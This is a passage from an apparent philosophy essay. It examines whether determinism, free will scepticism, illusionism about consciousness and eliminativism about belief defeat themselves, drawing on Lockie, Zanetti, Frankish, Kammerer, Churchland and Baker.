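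Elzein and Pernu's gap does not affect Huemer's argument. If determinism is true and "ought" implies "can" in the strict sense, nobody ever fails to fulfil a duty they have, even if having a duty doesn't require being able not to fulfil it. This is Huemer's step 4. He needs one duty that applies to everybody and one person who fails to fulfil it, not a proof that determinism rules out all duties.

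Determinists can therefore answer him by denying that the duty to believe only the truth applies to people who couldn't have avoided error. Elzein illustrates this kind of answer with the example of Ada, whose rich uncle collapses in front of her on the day he plans to change his will. Nobody knows she is there. If she leaves without calling an ambulance, she will inherit everything and his two small children will get nothing. This kind of answer implies that if determinism is true and she leaves, she never had a duty to call for help.

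Elzein thinks this makes little difference to how Ada should decide. Like Caruso choosing his shirt, Ada doesn't yet know what she will do and can believe that it depends on her decision. She can also see that it would be much better if her uncle lived. Our duties come from values like these, which don't depend on what she ends up doing. Similarly, a determinist can say that the tourist broke no duty, but that her belief was false and she would do well to look at a map.

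This answer to Huemer is coherent, but many people will find it incredible that Ada would do nothing she shouldn't by walking away. They could take this as a reason to reject determinism, or they could conclude that "ought" does not imply "can" in so strict a sense.

### The leeway argument

The disagreement about unbroken duties also matters for an argument that Chevarie-Cossette develops from Lockie's. It is aimed at leeway sceptics such as Skye, whether or not determinism is their reason:

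1. If nobody has leeway, there are no obligations.
2. If there are no obligations, nobody believes anything irrationally.
3. If nobody believes anything irrationally, nobody believes anything rationally.
4. So if nobody has leeway, nobody rationally believes in free will scepticism.

The argument allows that people can rationally believe things they are unable to doubt. It requires only that some irrationality exist. Being irrational means failing to meet an obligation, and calling some beliefs rational makes sense only where other beliefs could be irrational, which is why a table is neither rational nor irrational. Beings who were always rational could exist in an ideal world, but our world is not ideal.

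The first premise is the most vulnerable. Under determinism, "ought" implies "can" removes only the obligations that people fail to meet. Elzein defends the idea that we might have only the obligations we do meet, which Chevarie-Cossette dismisses as making sense only for a saint. Unlike saints, people would then have no unmet obligations only because they were unable to meet any others. That is strange but not obviously incoherent.

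Chevarie-Cossette thinks that if the argument works, leeway sceptics have two options. They can accept that people have leeway and deny free will for another reason, such as Strawson's regress argument. But it may be harder to deny that people are the source of what they do once we admit that they could have done something else. Alternatively, sceptics can give up the principle that "ought" implies "can", though many of them accept it, and some philosophers have used it to defend the claim that responsibility requires leeway.

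Chevarie-Cossette argues that a leeway sceptic can't keep the principle for actions while dropping it for beliefs. Sceptics might hope to drop it for beliefs because we obviously have obligations about what to believe and obviously don't control our beliefs directly. But a leeway sceptic thinks that we can't act otherwise either, so the same reasoning would lead them to drop the principle for actions too.

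A more promising idea is that norms of belief resemble rules of etiquette. A man in a tinfoil hat who can't stop believing contradictions is still irrational, just as the guest with the allergy still breaks a rule. Norms of belief, unlike moral duties, would then not imply "can". Chevarie-Cossette objects that etiquette doesn't matter for its own sake, whereas being guided by the truth generally does, even if some truths hardly matter, such as whether a beach has an odd number of grains of sand.

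This objection seems to confuse how much a standard matters with whether it applies to those who can't meet it. It matters a great deal whether a bridge can carry traffic, and a bridge that can't is bad, even though it had no power to be better. A belief that conflicts with the evidence could likewise be bad in a way that matters, whether or not the believer could have avoided it.

### Justification without duty

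Lockie's argument is also vulnerable if there is a good sense of "justified" that has nothing to do with duty, as most epistemologists accept. A determinist can agree that nobody ever fulfils or breaks a duty to reason well, and still say that her belief is justified because the evidence supports it. Zanetti therefore thinks that Lockie needs the further premise that anyone who judges determinism to be true is committed to the existence of duties as a thinker.

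Zanetti tests this by questioning the detective. If he says that the suspect is guilty but that he has no evidence, his position makes no sense. If he admits that he wasn't careful, he has reason to doubt his conclusion. But he can say that he was careful and has good evidence, and still deny that anyone has a duty to be careful. Denying the duty may be a mistake, but it doesn't undermine his view of the suspect. He can also aim at the truth without accepting a duty to do so, just as an archer can aim at the centre of the target without thinking she is obliged to.

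Determinists can still recommend their view to others. On Zanetti's account, judging that determinism is true commits a person to thinking that this judgement is correct and that there is good evidence for it. Neither commitment involves an obligation, and together they explain why determinists expect other people to be persuaded.

Lockie (2019), in *Preface to this Special Issue on Free Will and Epistemology*, anticipates this kind of reply. He accepts that epistemology has useful notions that don't involve duty, such as truth and reliability, but doubts that they could replace duty everywhere. Someone who proposes to abandon the idea that we ought to reason in certain ways seems to be claiming that we ought to abandon it. Before dismissing his argument, critics must show that there is an idea of justification that doesn't tacitly depend on duty and can serve every purpose the duty-based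 one does, including deciding whether to adopt the new idea.

Lockie finds some support in Alvin Goldman's causal theory of knowledge. Goldman proposed in 1967 that whether a person knows something depends partly on what caused their belief, but added that whether this analysis is correct is not a causal question. Lockie suspects that Goldman saw the danger of applying such a theory to itself.

It is fair to ask for an alternative, and Zanetti's looks like a good one. The determinist can say that there are no duties, and that the evidence supports this, without saying that we ought to abandon duties. Lockie would have to show that "the evidence supports this" means "you ought to believe this". The man in the tinfoil hat suggests that it doesn't, because the evidence is against his belief whether or not he has a duty to respond to it.

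Kearns objects that Lockie also relies on the disputed claim that determinism takes away our power to do otherwise, and that he treats compatibilists unfairly. Lockie accuses them of equivocating by using "power" in one sense for the past and the laws of nature and in another for our actions. According to Kearns, they carefully separate two senses. In the first, you have power over something if you can cause it to change. You have no power over the past in this sense, but it doesn't follow that you have none over your actions. In the second, you have power over something if you can act in some way such that, if you did, that thing would have been different. Some compatibilists say you do have this kind of power over the past or the laws, since if you had acted differently, one or the other would have been different.

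Zanetti thinks Lockie's result would be unsatisfying even if all his steps were right. Philosophers have used similar arguments against people who say we have no good reason to believe in an external world. If we can't think without that belief, and there is no evidence against it, it may be reasonable to keep it. But determinists claim to have evidence that free will does not exist. If they do, Lockie would have shown that we can't give up an assumption that our evidence indicates is false.

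## Denying that anyone is conscious, believes or acts

Determinists who argue for their view assume that people have thoughts and feelings, but some philosophers deny part of this. Illusionists hold that phenomenal consciousness seems to exist but does not, and eliminativists hold that nobody has beliefs or desires. Critics reply that only a conscious being can be under an illusion, and that anyone who denies that beliefs exist is expressing one. If the critics are right, these denials are false whenever anyone makes them, which is more than Lockie claimed to show about determinism.

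### What illusionists deny and what they keep

*Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (Frankish, 2016) compares consciousness with psychokinesis, the supposed power to move things by thought alone. Scientists who saw someone apparently do this could add a psychic force to physics, explain the power by a known force such as electromagnetism, or conclude that it was a trick and try to find out how it worked. Frankish recommends the third approach for consciousness, treating experience as a trick that the brain plays on itself. He wants to explain why people are so sure that their experiences have a feel, rather than how the brain produces the feel.

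He denies that experiences have phenomenal properties, the felt qualities that supposedly make up what it is like to taste coffee or have a toothache. Many philosophers who think everything is physical accept that these qualities exist, but say we are wrong to think of them as private or impossible to describe. Frankish doubts that anything would be left of a felt quality without such features.

Frankish accepts almost everything else. He accepts access consciousness, so he agrees that when you taste coffee, your senses respond to it, you enjoy it, and you can notice that you are tasting it and say so. He also accepts that people have beliefs and desires. Frankish (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, adds that if someone punched him on the nose, he would be in pain and would dislike it very much. He denies only that the pain would have a private quality beyond all the ways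 in which it affected him.

Galen Strawson denies that anyone has ultimate responsibility, but he has called the denial of consciousness the silliest claim ever made. He argues that if illusionists are right, nobody has ever suffered, even through famine, slavery and torture. Frankish replies that Hippocrates denied that epilepsy was a divine affliction without denying that people had seizures. Similarly, biologists gave up the idea of a vital force without concluding that nothing was alive.

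These comparisons work only if both sides mean the same thing by "consciousness". Frankish identifies it by examples, such as the states people are in when they smell gorgonzola or taste Marmite. Strawson could accept the examples and say that they share a felt quality. If "consciousness" means whatever is going on in these cases, illusionists do not deny it and do not contradict themselves by having it, so the charge of self-defeat has to be about the felt quality.

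Frankish denies the felt quality partly because we can explain our belief in it without supposing that it exists. If you could fully explain why people report UFOs without mentioning any UFOs, you would have good reason to discount the reports. Many philosophers, including some who think experience is not physical, accept that brain processes can explain everything we say about experience. Among them are epiphenomenalists, who then struggle to explain how Maria knows she is in pain. Frankish concludes instead that her belief in the felt quality of her pain is mistaken.

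### Whether an illusion is already an experience

An object can look like an impossible triangle without being one, because how it looks is one thing and how it is another. Searle denies that experiences leave room for this difference. In a passage that Frankish quotes, he says that with consciousness "the existence of the appearance is the reality". Karak (2024), in *What if We Seem to Seem and Not Seem?*, concludes that illusionism refutes itself. Illusionists replace the question of why experiences have a felt aspect with the question of why they seem to have one, and Karak thinks that the word "seem" brings back what they wanted to remove. The argument goes like this:

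1. If felt experience is an illusion, it seems to us that we have felt experiences.
2. Whenever something seems to us to be so, we are having a felt experience.
3. So if felt experience is an illusion, we have felt experiences.
4. But if felt experience is an illusion, we have none.
5. So felt experience is not an illusion.

Illusionists reject the second premise. Frankish uses "illusion" in a functional sense. To be under the illusion that something is present is to react as you would if it were, which includes being disposed to believe in it. The word "seems" often works this way in ordinary English. If it seems to an accountant that the figures are wrong, she is inclined to think they are, but she need not have a special sensation of wrongness.

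An after-image shows where the two sides disagree. If you stare at a bright red square for half a minute and then look at a white wall, you will see a greenish patch, though there is no such patch on the wall or in your brain. Everyone can agree that you are inclined to judge, wrongly, that something green is on the wall. The disagreement starts when you attend to your experience instead of the wall, because you will probably want to say that something greenish is there in your mind, whatever is on the wall.

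Phenomenal realists, who believe in felt qualities, think that this judgement cannot be wrong. They argue that if you doubt there is a green patch, you can still say that there seems to be one, but you cannot then say that there only seems to seem to be one. Frankish grants that nobody corrects sincere reports of this kind. Following Daniel Dennett, he suggests that our authority may be like that of a novelist, who cannot be wrong about the colour of her hero's hair because she made it up.

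On Frankish's account, staring at the red square leaves your visual system in a state much like the one a green patch would cause. Your brain monitors this state in a simplified way and represents it as a simple greenish quality, so you are strongly inclined to judge that you are having an experience with that quality. Nothing in the process has to be greenish, just as the word "green" does not have to be printed in green ink.

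Each side relies on a substantial assumption about what "seems" means. Realists must assume that an inclination to judge that there is a greenish quality, however detailed and irresistible the judgement, is never enough for there to seem to you to be one. They usually defend this by saying that you are directly acquainted with the quality, so there is nothing between you and it that could misrepresent it. Illusionists must assume that your brain can represent a greenish quality even though no such quality has ever existed, and that a description of what you represent and how you react leaves nothing out.

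The illusionists' assumption is hard to defend in detail. Jesse Prinz objects that people can see much finer differences than their beliefs could capture, so beliefs alone could not produce the illusion. Frankish replied in *Not Disillusioned* (2016) that the illusion may also draw on detailed sensory information, which need not be felt, though he admits that this is "hand-waving". Derk Pereboom, the free will sceptic, has suggested another reply. If your brain misrepresents the after-image as having a felt quality, it can also misrepresent its own representation of the after-image as having one. Frankish points out that this does not require an endless series of illusions, because a mental state seems to have a felt quality only when you attend to it, and people's attention soon runs out.

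If the functional sense of "seems" is intelligible, illusionism does not contradict itself. The robot that feels nothing could truly say, "It seems to me that I have felt experiences, but I don't." Asserting the claim does not make it false, whether the robot asserts it or we do. Someone looking at an after-image may still be more certain of the greenish quality than of any premise in an argument for illusionism. That would be a good reason to reject illusionism, but it is not the reason Karak gives.

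The functional sense also creates a problem for illusionists. Maung argues that if "seeming" refers only to our judgements, the case for illusionism threatens the justification of those judgements and not experience itself, which returns us to the paradox of phenomenal judgement. An unjustified judgement can still be true, so to get from "we would believe in felt qualities anyway" to "there are none", illusionists also need the principle that we should not believe in things we don't need to explain anything. Realists will answer that they did not introduce felt qualities to explain anything.

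### Why illusionism sounds absurd

Kammerer is an illusionist, but argues in *The illusion of conscious experience* that illusionists must explain why their view sounds crazy. Other illusions do not cause this difficulty. After measuring two lines that look unequal, most people can accept that the lines are the same length. You are presumably sure that you have two hands, but you can easily imagine that you are hallucinating them. It is much harder to imagine that you seem to be having an experience of red but are not having one.

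Mistakes about one's own experience are easier to imagine. In an example that Kammerer takes from Pereboom and Christopher Hill, members of a student fraternity cover a new recruit's eyes and warn him that they will cut his throat with a razor. When an object touches his neck, he judges that he is in pain, but he soon realises that it was an icicle and that he felt only cold. We can understand this as a hasty judgement about a sensation of cold. But we cannot easily imagine that everything appeared to him just as if he were in pain, although he was not in pain even for a moment.

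Kammerer suggests that the difficulty comes from a theory of the mind that is built into us and that we apply without being aware of it. According to this theory, something appears to a person when she is in the inner state that most resembles it. If Julie sees a red rose, she is in the inner state that most resembles the presence of a red rose. She could be in this state when there is no rose, so we have no trouble understanding how she could hallucinate one. Applied to experiences themselves, however, the theory has a different result:

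1. If it appears to Julie that she is having an experience of a red rose, she is in the inner state that most resembles an experience of a red rose.
2. Nothing resembles an experience of a red rose as much as an experience of a red rose.
3. So if it appears to Julie that she is having an experience of a red rose, she is having one.

We therefore cannot make sense of an experience that only appears to exist using our built-in concepts. Kammerer thinks the built-in theory is false, much as our untrained ideas about how objects move are false. The contradiction disappears if we define an appearance as a momentary disposition to believe something, one that reflection cannot remove. Illusionism is then no stranger than the view that objects only seem to have colours.

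Kammerer offers this ingenious explanation only as a possibility and does not claim to have evidence for it. Karak objects that it explains why our conviction is so strong but gives no reason to think the conviction mistaken. The objection is fair, since explaining why people find 2 + 2 = 5 absurd would not make it any less absurd. But if Kammerer is right about how our minds work, realists can no longer treat the apparent absurdity of illusionism as strong evidence against it, because illusionism would sound absurd even if it were true.

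### Judgements without a basis

In *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, Tartaglia raises a worry about rationality rather than consistency. Suppose you close your eyes and seem to see a vivid red patch. If illusionists who are also physicalists are right, there is nothing like the patch in your brain or anywhere else, and no felt redness. Your nervous system would cause you to judge that there is a red patch, but nothing would give you a reason to. Tartaglia compares this to being unable to stop yourself from saying something for which you have no evidence.

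Ordinary illusions are different in this respect. A straight stick in water looks bent, and this is a reason, though a misleading one, to think it is bent. If looking bent is only our inclination to judge that the stick is bent, it is hard to see how it could be a reason for that judgement.

Tartaglia also argues that physicalist illusionists undermine their own evidence. People learned what the physical world is like by relying on their experiences, and illusionists use this knowledge to argue that those experiences are illusory. Similarly, Egyptologists who found that a book central to their subject was completely unreliable would have to reconsider most of what they thought they knew. Tartaglia remains an illusionist about felt qualities but gives up physicalism, and proposes that experience belongs to a reality beyond the world of space and time that science describes.

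Frankish replies that only the felt quality is illusory. You may be right that there is a red postbox in front of you even if you are wrong that your experience of it has a reddish feel. Evolution has given us senses that reliably track useful properties of things, and scientists have learned to correct them. This seems a good answer to the worry about physics, because a physicist who reads a dial has to be right about the dial but needs no opinion about what seeing it is like.

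However, the reply depends on a disputed view of what justifies beliefs. On the view that Mogensen found promising, your belief that it has snowed is justified by how the garden looks to you. If that requires a felt experience, and nobody has felt experiences, then nobody is justified in believing anything on the basis of sight. Illusionists could then no longer appeal to the evidence of neuroscience, and their view would be like Tommy's belief that he will acquire no justified beliefs that day: it might be true, but nobody could justifiably hold it. They can avoid this by saying that beliefs are justified when reliable processes produce them, as Frankish's remarks about the senses suggest. So illusionism defeats itself in this way only if justification depends on felt experience.

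### The charge of cognitive suicide

Illusionists explain how experience can seem to exist by appealing to what people are disposed to believe. Anyone who thinks there are no beliefs cannot use this explanation. Descartes was willing to doubt a great deal, but insisted that people can mostly be confident about what is in their own minds. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Eliminative Materialism* explains, eliminativists deny that some of the mental states he took for granted exist.

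Paul Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, argued that our everyday talk of beliefs and desires is a theory for explaining and predicting what people do. He argued that it explains little about sleep, memory or mental illness, and has hardly improved since the ancient Greeks. He expected neuroscience to replace it. Chemists once thought that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston, and later concluded that it did not exist. Churchland thought the same could happen with beliefs. Our brains would still guide our behaviour, but nothing in them would correspond to the belief that it is raining.

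The American philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker described this position as "cognitive suicide". Her charge can be put as follows:

1. Someone who sincerely asserts something expresses a belief in it.
2. The eliminativist sincerely asserts that nobody has beliefs.
3. So the eliminativist has a belief.
4. So what the eliminativist asserts is false.

The charge is that nobody can sincerely assert "nobody has beliefs" without making it false. Tommy's belief that he has no beliefs had the same problem. This does not make the claim contradictory, since it would be true in a world that contained only stones. Slagle (2020) argues in *Yes, Eliminative Materialism Is Self‐Defeating* that even contemplating eliminativism, without speaking, involves the kinds of mental state it rejects.

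Paul Churchland answered with a parody that Patricia Churchland also used to defend determinism. In it, a vitalist argues that anyone who denies vital spirit must be dead. The vitalist assumes that only vital spirit could make someone alive, and Paul Churchland thinks Baker similarly assumes that only beliefs could make an utterance an assertion.

The comparison works better for determinism than for eliminativism. Vitalists and their critics can see that the critic is alive, and they disagree about the explanation. Determinists and their opponents can likewise agree that people reason. But it is not obvious what Churchland and Baker agree needs explaining. If it is the sounds people make and their effects on one another, beliefs may be a poor explanation that we can replace. If it is people telling each other what they think, beliefs are part of what we have to explain. The parody also fits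 the view that beliefs are brain processes more easily than the view that there are none, because a biologist who said that life is a chemical process was not denying that anything was alive.

Churchland conceded in 1993 that nobody can deny our everyday psychology in its own terms without some tension. But he promised that a new framework would remove the tension, and that "we need only construct it, and move in". People would then state the criticism without using the idea of belief. In his 1981 paper he had speculated that people in such a future might link their brains directly, as nerve fibres link the two halves of a single brain, and so cooperate without exchanging sentences.

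Lockie finds the promise "rather breezy", since we did not construct our present framework and nobody has shown that creatures like us could live in a different one. Churchland proposes to give up much besides belief, including truth, rationality and logic. To recommend the new framework, he has to call it better, and it is unclear what "better" could mean without these ideas. Lockie allows that we could replace any one of our standards while relying on the others. It doesn't follow that we could replace all of them at once, just as being able to doubt any one thing doesn't show that we can doubt everything.

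Eliminativists often complain that arguments like Baker's beg the question. Lockie (2003), in *Transcendental arguments against eliminativism*, argues that they cannot consistently make this complaint, given their own position. One reason to think so is that begging the question is a fault in reasoning, and people reason by believing one thing on the basis of another.

Churchland could reply that he is only assuming the old theory, and using its vocabulary, in order to show that it is wrong. This is a reasonable way to show that a theory leads to trouble, but it does not tell us how to state Churchland's own position without that vocabulary. Until somebody supplies the new terms, no statement of eliminativism avoids Baker's charge. This does not prove that one is impossible, and some philosophers still defend the view, including Tümkaya (2023, *In defence of Churchland-style eliminative materialism*).

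Eliminativists also face Chevarie-Cossette's principle about claims that would leave us no reason to believe them if they were true. If nobody has beliefs, nobody has a reason to believe anything, including eliminativism. Churchland might accept this and say that the evidence supports eliminativism whether or not anyone believes it. A determinist replied similarly to Lockie that the evidence supports her view even if she has no duty to accept it. But evidence supports a claim by making it more likely to be true, so an eliminativist who also gives up the concept of truth can't make this reply.

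### Without beliefs, nobody acts

Anyone who denies that there are beliefs and desires also has to give up much of what we ordinarily think about action. Kaitlyn packs her passport because she wants to go to Switzerland and believes that it is a different country. If she had no beliefs or desires, a neuroscientist could still explain how her hand put the passport in a bag. But she would not have done it for a reason, so on the usual conception of agency she would not be an agent.

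Mental action would disappear as well. To work out a sum, a person has to want the answer and believe that each step follows from the last. Without these states, numbers might still come to mind in the right order, as they appear in order on an adding machine. People would have agency only in the very thin sense in which some theorists ascribe it to bacteria.

Eliminativists could say that neuroscience will draw its own distinction between packing a bag and a knee-jerk reflex, perhaps by how flexibly the brain controls each movement. That seems likely, but if the new distinction separated the same cases and let us predict when arguments would change what people did, it would be hard to see why we should call it a replacement for acting for reasons rather than an account of it.

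Denying free will does not have these consequences. A free will sceptic can say that Kaitlyn packed her passport intentionally, for a good reason, after thinking about what she would need. The sceptic denies only that Kaitlyn had the kind of control that would make her deserve praise or blame. Strawson's regress argument depends on people acting for reasons, since it begins with the claim that we do what we do because of the way we are, including our preferences. Eliminativism implies that nobody has free will, because having free will requires being able to act, but free will scepticism does not imply eliminativism.

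People sometimes confuse denying free will with denying agency when they say that our brains make our decisions and we do not. If they mean that earlier events in the brain caused the decision, a sceptic about free will can agree and still believe that people decide. If they mean that nobody ever decides anything, because only neurons do, they are denying agency, and a sceptic who agreed would have to answer Baker as well as the compatibilists.

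### Asserting a denial and believing it

The four denials differ in what happens when somebody asserts or believes them:

| Denial | Would asserting it make it false? | Could anyone be justified in believing it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has felt experiences | Only if seeming is itself a felt experience | Yes, unless justification requires felt experience |
| Nobody has beliefs | Yes, if sincere assertion requires belief | No, because nobody could believe it without its being false |
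| Nobody acts | Yes, because asserting is an act | Perhaps, if beliefs can form without any action |
| Nobody has free will | No | Yes, unless rational belief requires free will |

Denying agency differs from denying belief when the denial is unspoken. Saying aloud that nobody ever does anything is itself an action. But people acquire many beliefs without doing anything, as when they see snow through a window. A Weather Watcher whose thoughts merely happen to it might come to believe, correctly, that it never acts. Philosophers who think that every judgement is a mental action would disagree, but Strawson thinks that judging happens to us.

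Even so, it would be hard for such a creature to be justified in a philosophical belief of this kind. It could not look for objections or go back over a step that seemed doubtful. If an objection occurred to it and its opinion changed, that would be due to luck or good design. On Lockie's view, justification depends on how responsibly we inquire, so the creature could not be justified at all. If a belief is instead justified whenever a reliable process produces it, the creature might be justified, as long as its thoughts reliably followed the evidence.

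Baker's charge against Churchland does not apply to the denial of free will, because an assertion does not have to be free in the sense that responsibility requires. A witness who is too honest to lie could not have given any other answer, and she may deserve no credit for it, but she has still told the court what she believes. In the same way, a sceptic can assert that nobody has free will without deserving praise or blame for saying so. To show that the sceptic's assertion makes the claim false, a critic would have to show that asserting something requires the control that would make a person deserve praise or blame for it.
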